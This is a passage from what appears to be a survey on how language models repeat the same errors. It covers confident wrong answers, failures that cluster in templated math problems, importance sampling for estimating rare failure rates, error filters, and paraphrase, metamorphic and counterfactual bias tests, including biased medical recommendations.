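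The Claude scores are also surprisingly low, given that Althoubi measured 63% on the full GPQA Diamond set for Qwen3 8B with reasoning, a far smaller model from 2025. Ding's 48 questions may have been unusually hard, or the way the Claude models received them may have lowered the scores. Some reference answers may also be wrong, as Ding acknowledges. On six of 46 questions, gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models gave answers that differed from the listed one, and on one of those all four chose D when the listed answer was B. The Claude results suggest that newer models still agree on wrong answers, but the rates are probably not typical.

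### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model repeats a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six runs, one without sampling and five at temperature 0.5. Then they put a short introduction before each question. In one version, the user is a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. With these introductions, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

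The researchers measured the model's certainty about these new errors in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold. The models were versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2, all from 2024. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

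Many of the same questions produced confident errors under both introductions. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by the probability of the first token, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. For random selections of the same number of errors, the overlap was 8%. With confidence measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 19%, compared with 7% for random selections.

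At least two of the six example errors in the paper are defensible answers. One model changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, and "species richness" is the usual term. Another named Molly Parker as the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played her in the original series. Other examples are plainly wrong, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. Simhi and colleagues removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors with automatic filters for synonyms and similar wording, but those filters would not catch a different answer that is also correct.

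The study still shows that stability depends on both the model and the particular input. The same model can answer a question correctly in every run when the question appears alone, but give a confident wrong answer when a few irrelevant sentences come before it.

With common misconceptions, by contrast, the model may have learned the wrong answer well. *The Confidence Manifold* compared semantic entropy with probes on TruthfulQA, using four models released between 2019 and 2024. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, and the probes had 0.80 to 0.94. On three sets of ordinary questions and factual claims, however, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its hidden states.

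A probe may not work that well in use, for two reasons. The researchers gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers to read and did not test the probes on answers the models had written themselves. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on other datasets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, although training on several datasets at once helped the larger models.

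### Reading electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of curves. In March 2026, Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*) gave 13 ECG images to five models, five times each in separate conversations. The models answered six multiple-choice questions about each image, such as whether the rhythm was regular.

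The researchers measured repeatability with Fleiss' kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each option comes up. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Model | Accuracy | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.727 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.513 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.198 |
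| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.030 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most repeatable of the models that Stelling and colleagues tested, with a kappa of 0.73, but it was also the least accurate, at 52%. It must have repeated many of its errors, although the researchers did not count them. The most accurate model was the least repeatable. Stelling and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 40 ECGs in which DeepSeek was more repeatable than GPT-4o but less accurate.

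The ranking is uncertain because, with only 13 images, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 24 percentage points either way. Always giving the most common label would have scored 75.6%, better than any of the models. Kappa can also be low for a model that answers consistently, if nearly all its answers fall into one category. ChatGPT-5.3 had a kappa of only 0.126 on rhythm, but it may well have answered "regular" in almost every run, since that was the correct answer for 11 of the 13 images and it was right 83% of the time.

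In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model agrees with its own output. They had ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce an output and then judge whether it met the original instruction. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes physicians had confirmed in an existing dataset.

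### Models from the second half of 2026

No count of stable errors appears to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is about the confidence models state, which is not the same as repetition. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit published in September, asked models from six companies to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Of the 167 wrong answers that came with a number, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more and 15 had one below 50. That 72% share fell to about half after a provisional review of the scoring, which means many of the apparent errors were disputable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

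A confident answer might still change in the next run. The audit shows that models from mid-2026 often give wrong answers without warning, but Tan and colleagues' finding about model size is still based on models from 2024. Repeating their count on newer models would require only a set of questions with reference answers and about 16 runs per question.

### Possible causes

Some apparent stable errors may come from faulty reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that reliably answers correctly will give the same "wrong" answer every time. Such cases wouldn't disappear as models improve, so they could produce the pattern that Tan and colleagues found. But a second model that also reliably answered correctly would appear to share the error. Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's stable errors, so at most that share of Qwen's stable errors can come from questions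 with a faulty reference answer that both models reliably answer correctly.

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from misconceptions that are common in the training data. The results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. The small overlap between models counts somewhat against it as the main cause, because models that learn from much of the same public text should pick up many of the same misconceptions. However, the larger model may lack some of them, and Ding found considerably more overlap between gpt-4.1 and the two smaller Claude models on questions that both got wrong. Misconceptions also can't easily explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced, since those models had just given the right answers.

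Models may also repeat a wrong answer because they favor certain answer positions. Ding's reordering test supports this explanation for multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't apply to open questions such as those in TriviaQA.

A third hypothesis, suggested by Ding, is that post-training can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Simhi and colleagues' comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is consistent with this hypothesis. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The two versions failed on partly different questions, so the comparison doesn't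 directly measure how tuning changes a given error.

Written reasoning is the only one of these possible causes that a researcher has switched on and off in an otherwise unchanged model. The increase in matching wrong answers that Althoubi found on MATH-500 with reasoning on also appeared on GPQA Diamond, where the chance of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74 for Qwen3 32B. The options and their order were the same in both modes, so Althoubi argues that a fixed preference for certain positions can't explain the difference. The reasoning may commit the model to an answer before it writes the answer down. The final choice would then vary little between runs unless their reasoning took a different course.

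## How failures gather in particular kinds of input

A count of stable errors doesn't show whether the affected questions have anything in common. This is hard to tell with trivia questions, because they differ in many ways at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used school mathematics problems instead, to see which details were associated with failure. They replaced the names, objects and numbers in nine GSM8K-style word problems with blanks. They then filled the blanks in every permitted way, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and used a formula to calculate the reference answer for each version.

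They tested three small models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a failure when the majority vote over several runs was wrong or tied, which is a looser standard than requiring a stable error.

### One value behind most failures

In three cases, most of a model's failures on a problem had the same value in one of the blanks. The last column shows how often that value occurs among all versions of the problem.

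| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Share of versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water in a given ratio | 1 cup of water | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fraction of juggling balls that are blue | 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yearly harvest from a field | Field size of 35 | 81% | 11% |

In one version of the sugar problem, Katy makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15:1, and uses 736 teaspoons and cups in total. The reference answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar. In three of four published runs, Qwen answered 360 because it converted the water to teaspoons, assuming that a cup equals 16 teaspoons (a US cup holds 48). Every version of the problem adds teaspoons to cups, which can be confusing, but Qwen rarely failed when the second number in the ratio wasn't 1.

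The other two examples are plain arithmetic. gpt-oss had to count the blue golf balls among 168 balls, where half were golf balls and 2/7 of those were blue. It calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini had to multiply 35 square yards by 43 pineapples per square yard, which makes 1,505. Of five published runs, one was right, three gave 1,495 and one gave 1,455. A consistency check would have detected the disagreement between these runs, but a majority vote would still have returned 1,495.

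Names, drinks and places made little difference. Failures were spread about evenly over them and clustered on particular numbers.

### Measuring the concentration

Kim, Gu and colleagues measure the clustering with total variation distance, which compares the failures with an even spread. If a blank has $n$ possible values and $p_j$ is the share of failures with value $j$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|p_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

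The distance is 0 when all $n$ values have the same share of the failures and $1 - 1/n$ when one value has them all. The number of cups in the sugar problem has 15 possible values. If one value accounts for 86% of failures and the other 14 share the rest equally, the distance is 0.86 − 1/15, or about 0.79.

The gap in failure rates between inputs usually grows with the number of votes, because voting helps only on inputs where the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers to each question and is wrong in 30% of runs on one input and 70% on another. In single runs, the second input fails 2.3 times as often as the first. With a majority vote over 15 runs, the failure rates become 5% and 95%, so the second fails 19 times as often.

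Gemini's failures on the harvest problem were concentrated in very few versions of it. The failure rate fell from 0.87% with four votes to 0.13% with eight and 0.095% with 16. The 81% in the table above appears to come from eight votes. With 16, the distances were so close to their maximum that about 99% of the failures must have contained the number 35, and about 99% the number 43. Only 150 of the problem's 81,000 versions involve 35 × 43. The vote failed about half the time on those 150 and almost never on the rest. A tester who tried 1,000 random versions with 16 votes each would have a 39% chance of seeing no failures.

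Some of the rise in distance occurs because voting leaves fewer failures, which can cover fewer values. Ten failures can involve at most ten of a blank's 50 values, so the distance is at least 0.80 even if they occur at random. This matters for Qwen's sugar problem, where 16 votes left the equivalent of only about 20 failures in 101,250 versions. Each set of numbers in that problem appears with nine combinations of name and drink, so those 20 may represent just two or three different calculations.

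Chance is a much less likely explanation for the result with eight votes. About 75 versions then fail, which amounts to roughly eight different calculations, and about seven of those would have to involve a single cup of water. That would almost never happen if failures were unrelated to the number of cups.

### The cross-entropy method

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many inputs. A model with "five-nines" reliability is right 99.999% of the time, so it fails on 0.001% of inputs. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million randomly chosen inputs. If failures cluster in certain kinds of input, a tester can use fewer inputs by sampling those kinds more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards.

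The correction is called importance sampling. Let $P(Z)$ be the original probability of choosing version $Z$, which is the same for all versions, and $Q(Z)$ the probability under the new sampling scheme. Let $f(Z)$ be 1 if the vote fails and 0 if it succeeds. After $M$ draws from $Q$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu}_Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(Z_i)\,\frac{P(Z_i)}{Q(Z_i)}$$

If the new scheme picks a version five times as often as the original would, each failure on that version counts as one fifth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, as long as $Q$ gives every version that can fail some chance of being drawn.

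To find a good $Q$, Kim, Gu and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein proposed in 1999 for rare events and optimisation problems. It starts with an even distribution over the values of each blank. In every round, the program draws versions of the problem, runs the model on them and keeps the failures. It gives each failure $n$ the weight $w_n = P(Z_n)/Q_t(Z_n)$, where $Q_t$ is the current distribution. For blank $i$, it then computes the weighted share of failures that had value $j$:

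$$Q'_{t+1}(Z_i = j) = \frac{\sum_{n \in \text{failures}} w_n\,\mathbb{1}(z_{n,i} = j)}{\sum_{n \in \text{failures}} w_n}$$

One round may contain only a few failures, so the program moves just a tenth of the way towards the new shares:

$$Q_{t+1} = 0.1\,Q'_{t+1} + 0.9\,Q_t$$

If a round has no failures, the distribution doesn't change. After ten rounds, the program mixes in a share $\lambda$ of the original distribution so that it keeps sampling every region. The researchers tried $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

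In an invented example, a single blank has ten possible values. Of 10,000 inputs in the first round, 100 fail, 80 with value A and 20 with value B. All weights are still 1, so the new shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of A rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

The second round draws A and B more often, so on average it produces 136 failures with A and 22 with B. The weights are now 0.1/0.17 = 0.59 for A and 0.1/0.11 = 0.91 for B, and multiplying the counts by them gives 80 and 20 again. Without the weights, the heavier sampling of A would make it look as if A fails more often.

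| | A | B | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After round 1 | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| After round 2 | 0.233 | 0.119 | 0.081 |
| After round 10 | 0.556 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| After mixing with $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.159 | 0.041 |

A final sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 440 failures instead of 100. After weighting, the estimated failure rate is still 1%, but its standard error falls from 10% of the rate to about 5%. Random sampling would need 3.6 times as many inputs for the same precision, not counting the work of finding the distribution.

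### Savings and failure rates

The savings that Kim, Gu and colleagues report include that work. The table shows nine of the 17 model-problem pairs that had failures with 16 votes, using $\lambda$ = 0.1. The distance is for the most uneven blank, and the saving is the number of random inputs needed for each input the new method uses.

| Model and problem | Failure rate | Distance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
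| Gemini, harvest | 0.095% | 0.97 | 156 |
| Qwen, harvest | 0.31% | 0.88 | 17 |
| Qwen, fish lengths | 0.061% | 0.90 | 16 |
| Gemini, dice | 0.34% | 0.85 | 11 |
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.020% | 0.94 | 6.9 |
| gpt-oss, fish lengths | 0.025% | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 0.052% | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| Qwen, dice | 7.2% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | 0.22 | 1.0 |

The 156-fold saving is far above the median of 4.4 across all 17 pairs, and for five pairs the saving was less than twofold. Even Gemini's harvest result drops to 85 when $\lambda$ is 0.3.

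The researchers also measured these savings under favorable conditions. They tried many sample sizes and reported the best trade-off, which a tester would not know in advance. They simulated the runs by drawing from 16 to 40 stored answers per version, and collecting those had required generating well over a million answers for a typical problem.

More precise estimates reveal differences between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. The fish problem asks for the combined length of the fish attached to another fish, as a percentage of that fish's length. With 16 votes, all three models answer it correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Their failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen, so Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. None of these rates is close to five-nines reliability, which allows a failure rate of at most 0.001%. With eight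 votes, ten of the 27 pairs had no failures, so those pairs provide no evidence about whether failures cluster at that number of votes.

### Where the method breaks down

Gemini's failures on the popcorn problem were spread over many values, and the method saved nothing. Kim, Gu and colleagues expect the same result when a model is weak at a task or when testers score single runs instead of votes.

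The sampling scheme also treats the blanks as independent, multiplying a separate probability for each one. This works when all failures involve 35 × 43. If a model failed only on 35 × 43 and 25 × 17, the scheme would also waste samples on 35 × 17 and 25 × 43, which the model gets right.

A problem about eggs shows a more awkward interaction. Jaime has 57 eggs and seven tables that hold seven eggs each, so eight eggs don't fit. In six of eight published runs, gpt-oss divided 57 by 7 and answered with the remainder, 1, as if Jaime could use an eighth table. This shortcut gives the right answer whenever fewer eggs are left over than one table holds. Separate probabilities for each number cannot represent that comparison. They can only favour large leftovers and small tables, which wastes some draws but still reduced the number needed by a factor of 4.4.

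A scheme that misses a whole group of failures is more dangerous, because the result can look precise. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example from a different setting, in which the prompt stays fixed and only the model's output varies. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then estimated its remaining failure rate by importance sampling from an altered version that failed more often. For one task, direct sampling from the trained model found 21 failures, a rate of 0.012%. The importance-sampling estimate was about 1/77 of that rate, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 1/50 of it. The altered model had produced none of the faulty programs that the trained model wrote. On tasks where it reproduced at least 90% of them, the importance-sampling estimate was between 0.80 and 1.37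 times the direct rate.

Mixing in the original distribution reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, only about 1,000 of 10,000 draws come from the original distribution, and they would probably include none of the failures from a group that makes up one in 10,000 inputs.

At minimum, someone must be able to describe the inputs as a template with blanks and compute the right answers. Most questions people ask a language model don't have this form. The three models are also small by current standards, so the results don't show how strongly failures cluster in the leading models of late 2026.

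### Filters learned from outputs

Where there is no template, a tester can look for patterns in what the model writes. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes PALLA, a system for tasks where a program can check whether an output is valid. PALLA collects outputs from a model, uses the checker to pick out the invalid ones and groups them by error message where there is one. It then uses a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to write short Python functions that recognise each kind of mistake, and discards functions that would reject more than 1% of valid outputs. The remaining functions, called prefix filters, check an answer as the original model writes it and stop it as soon as a known mistake appears, so the model can try again.

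In one test, Qwen2.5 7B had to write functions in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. PALLA learned 20 filters, which together caught 74.2% of the invalid outputs. The three most active filters caught 51.7%, with a 95% interval from 44.4% to 59.0%. One filter, which detects three operations that don't exist in MLIR, such as "torch.aten.softmax", matched 35% of the errors.

The next table gives the share of errors that the three most active filters caught for each model and task. The summaries had to leave out personal details, and molecules counted as errors if they were chemically impossible or scored poorly as potential drugs.

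| Model | MLIR | Molecules | Summaries | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.5% | 16.8% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | 35.5% | 48.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.0% | 38.4% | 42.3% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 48.2% | 32.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.3% | 62.4% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The 51.7% is the highest MLIR result of the five models. Gemma's result is zero because 95% of its TypeScript programs were valid, which left only 25 invalid ones to learn from. This approach therefore needs much larger samples to find anything in models that rarely fail.

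The MLIR test shows that mistakes recur across runs, but it also gives little evidence about different kinds of input, because the model received the same general request every time. The TypeScript and summary tests are more relevant because they used 150 programming problems and 150 conversations respectively. In the summaries, most leaks were people's names, and simple filters for phrases such as "named" followed by a capitalised word caught many of them.

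Even so, a filter describes only the text of a wrong answer. A developer can use it to block "torch.aten.softmax", but a user can't tell from it which requests are likely to produce that error. It also works only for mistakes that are visible in the text, so it could not identify 1,495 as a wrong answer without the question.

### Evidence from ordinary test questions

Existing benchmarks provide weaker evidence that failures also cluster outside templates. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong reference answers and ambiguous wording. The leading models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary word problems. They also found previously unknown patterns of problems that those models consistently got wrong. Because the questions had been revised,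 faulty reference answers are less likely to have produced these patterns.

Much larger collections of errors exist, but they group errors by the type of mistake. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and sort them into 17 categories, such as computation errors and missing required elements. The small number of categories isn't itself evidence of clustering, because the sorting model's instructions set a maximum. A tester also can't use a category such as "logical reasoning error" to identify which questions to avoid. One result does involve the inputs. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the number of factual errors was disproportionately high in health, higher even than in history.

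Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue from published collections like this one that a model used for a fixed purpose makes a limited number of recurring mistakes. They cite a study of 14 models in which two error types made up 86.35% of failures on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. One of these, "AssertionError", usually means only that a program ran and returned a wrong result, so it covers many unrelated mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive measurement is missing, namely how often new kinds of failure still appear as more failures are collected from a single application.

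## Checks that reword the question or change one detail

Running the same prompt again doesn't remove a stable error, but changing the prompt might. A paraphrase test rewords the question. A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should change the output predictably or not at all. A counterfactual swap changes only one detail of a case, such as a person's name, sex, ethnicity or dialect. None of these tests needs a reference answer, because the tester only has to know how the two outputs should be related.

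Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$, $T$ the change and $R$ the relation that should hold. The model passes the test if

$$R\big(f(x),\, f(T(x))\big)$$

is true. For paraphrases and swaps, $R$ usually means "the same answer". If the model fails and the tester's expectation was right, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the model passes, both answers may still be wrong. A stable error therefore comes to light only if the change affects whatever makes the model fail.

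| Check | Example | Stable errors it exposes | Stable errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which is closer to the North Pole, London or Montreal?" | Those tied to one wording | Those the model makes in any wording |
| Metamorphic test | "Which is further south?" should get the other city | Those that break the expected relation | Those that fit together with the model's other wrong answers |
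| Counterfactual swap | The same patient with another ethnicity | Those that affect one version only | Those that affect both versions alike |

GPT-5's answer about London and Montreal could pass the first two checks. If the model treats cold places as northern, it will also answer that Montreal is closer to the North Pole and that London is further south. The three answers would be consistent but wrong. Asking for each city's latitude might expose the contradiction, if the model gives the latitudes correctly.

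### Errors that a different wording corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the October 2026 paper that distinguishes semantic illusions from confabulations, Kim, Gal and colleagues measured how often another version of a prompt produces the right answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they prepared 30 paraphrases, several instructions about how to answer, and five sampling settings. They then gave each wrong answer to the original prompt one of three labels. The shares below are for ten variants per question.

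| Label | Answers across all versions of the prompt | Share of errors | Share when one instruction allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one is right | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | None is right and none expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | None is right and at least one expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |

Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). The researchers also checked that the paraphrases gave nothing away. If $A$ is the right answer, $Q$ the original question and $V$ a paraphrase, the added information is

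$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

This was close to zero on average for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so hints in the paraphrases don't explain why the model could correct only some errors.

The variants include different sampling settings, so some of the errors in the 62% may be unstable ones that repeated sampling would also have revealed. The figure is therefore not the share of stable errors that rewording exposes. The labels also require reference answers, because without them a tester can see that the answers differ but not whether any of them is right.

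However, the 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that a comparison of all the versions could have missed, because an error that stays the same in every version, with no sign of doubt, is a confabulation by definition. The true share may be lower, since a confabulation can also be wrong in a different way each time.

A model that can answer a question correctly often does so on only a small share of its paraphrases. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. If paraphrases succeed independently at those rates, five of them would produce at least one right answer 61% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama. A majority vote could still return a wrong answer, because the right one is in the minority.

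Allowing the model to say "I don't know" had a larger effect than rewording did. With that option, the model expressed uncertainty in most cases where it had confabulated, which at least warns the user. Seven existing detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, although the results varied widely between detectors.

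The distinction also helps a developer choose a repair. Without the "I don't know" option, the same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Trying a few paraphrases first takes little effort, yet a review of 91 papers by Kim, Gal and colleagues found that most of the papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had never done so.

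### Prompts that add definitions and examples

A tester can also give the model more help than a paraphrase does. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models from 2023 to 2025 label online comments as toxic or not. The initial prompt named only the task. Later prompts added a definition, four labelled examples or both, and some used examples that a program had selected. On average, a new prompt corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small.

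This average counts every combination of error and prompt, so it isn't the share of errors that at least one prompt corrected and can't be compared directly with the 62% above. It also seems to include some prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, since each model's total is a multiple of eight and only five prompts were designed to fit the task.

The correct definition alone gave a similar result. The models changed 11.3% of their labels, and average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. Because there were only two possible labels, these figures imply that the definition corrected about 33% of the wrong labels and made about 6% of the right ones wrong. A reviewer who checked every changed label would find that a little more than half were initially wrong, but would miss two-thirds of the initial errors.

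The errors that models stated with high confidence were the hardest to correct. New prompts fixed 51.8% of errors with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those above 90%. In a separate test, Casanova and colleagues gave the model examples, then gave it the definition, and finally asked it to reconsider. After all three steps, it had corrected 18.7% of its errors.

Models that are easy to correct can also be easy to mislead. Given a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its errors but changed 21.0% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its initial accuracy was 78%, so the gains and losses were each about 16 percentage points, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

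Casanova and colleagues ran every prompt at temperature 0 and did not test whether the initial errors recurred across runs. Whether a comment is toxic depends on the dataset's policy, so some of the "errors" are disagreements about what counts as toxic. Prompts corrected a somewhat larger share of errors, 45%, when the task was to recognise irony or subjective statements.

### Changes with a predictable effect

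Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers often have no practical way to know a program's correct output. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, applied the idea to language processing. Its invariance tests change something irrelevant, such as the destination in a message to an airline, and check that the program still rates the writer's mood the same way. Its directional tests make a change that should shift the rating in only one direction. For example, adding an insult should not make the program rate the message as more positive.

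Gemini often gets the harvest problem wrong, answering 1,495 pineapples for 35 square yards with 43 on each. Changing the number of square yards would make this error easy to catch. Adding one square yard should add 43 pineapples. If the model correctly gives 1,548 for 36 square yards, its two answers differ by 53, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong without calculating either product.

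This works because the error occurs at one particular pair of numbers and the change produces a different pair. If a model left out the same step in every version of a problem, its answers could rise by the right amount each time and still all be wrong. Ding's reordering of multiple-choice options was also an invariance test.

### Models that judge their own output

A model's later judgment of its own output should also be consistent with that output. Mancoridis and Hitzig built 12 tests on this principle. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the six-yard line on a soccer field as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked, but answered no when asked whether the example had all those attributes.

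The tests covered ten models and 491 concepts, which are reusable pieces of knowledge such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. A score of 0 means the model agreed with itself as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means it always agreed with itself. A disagreement shows the model made a mistake either in writing the output or in judging it. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the model may have applied the same wrong idea twice.

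To see whether self-agreement goes with reliability, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. For model $m$ and concept $c$, let $Y_{m,c}$ be the weighted share of those mistakes that the model repeated, $A_{m,c}$ its accuracy on medical exam questions and $C_{m,c}$ its self-consistency score. They fitted the equation

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{m,c}] = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{m,c} + \beta_2 C_{m,c})$$

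to 440 pairs of models and concepts. The coefficient $\beta_2$ was 1.116, which means that a self-consistency score higher by 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, at the same exam accuracy.

The evidence for this link is weaker than one would expect from 440 pairs, because it comes mainly from differences between the ten models. The p-value was below one in a million when the researchers allowed only for similarities within each concept, but 0.036 when they also allowed for similarities within each model (two-way clustering).

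Within a single model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a concept's score did not indicate whether the model would make mistakes on it. The 95% interval, about −0.5 to 0.8, still allows a modest link in either direction. For now, the score may help to compare models, but it can't locate the concepts on which a model fails.

Self-consistency may also partly measure a tendency to say yes. A model that approves almost anything will often agree with its earlier output and may also approve a flawed medical answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate self-consistency from this tendency. Much of the link also depended on one test, in which the model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Omissions are common mistakes in the medical set too, such as leaving out the symptoms that should send a patient to hospital.

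### The same patient with a different background

Counterfactual swaps can check whether a model treats groups alike. They can also reveal a bias that the reference answers share. Casanova and colleagues mention that the labels in Jigsaw, a collection of forum comments, are known to mark African American Vernacular English as toxic too often. A model that copied this bias would score well against those labels, but a tester could expose the bias by writing the same comment in two dialects.

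In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues kept the clinical details of each case the same and changed labels such as the patient's race, income, housing and sexual orientation. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

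The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. This difference alone doesn't show which recommendation is wrong. The models may have recommended unnecessary scans for rich patients, failed to recommend useful ones for poor patients, or both. If they had recommended too few scans for both groups equally, changing the patient's income would not have revealed the error.

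The researchers therefore also used a baseline from physicians. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives the figure as six to seven times more often "than other groups". That is a different claim, because a comparison with other groups shows that the models treated groups unequally, not that their recommendations were clinically wrong.

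An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on individual models. It used 500 cases, each presented with 23 different backgrounds and in a control version that mentioned none. Nine models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

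| Question | Models with significant differences from the control |
|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 |
| Which further tests are needed? | 4 of 9 |
| Should the patient go home or be admitted? | 7 of 9 |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 |

The differences in urgency were small, with scores about 3% above the control. Some could be due to chance. With 23 backgrounds, nine models and four questions, there are 828 comparisons, and about 41 would look significant at the 5% level even if the models had no bias. The differences in mental health assessments were much larger. GPT-4o's score for unhoused patients, for example, was 73.3% above the control. Healthcare Innovation reports that the main differences in the published study remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

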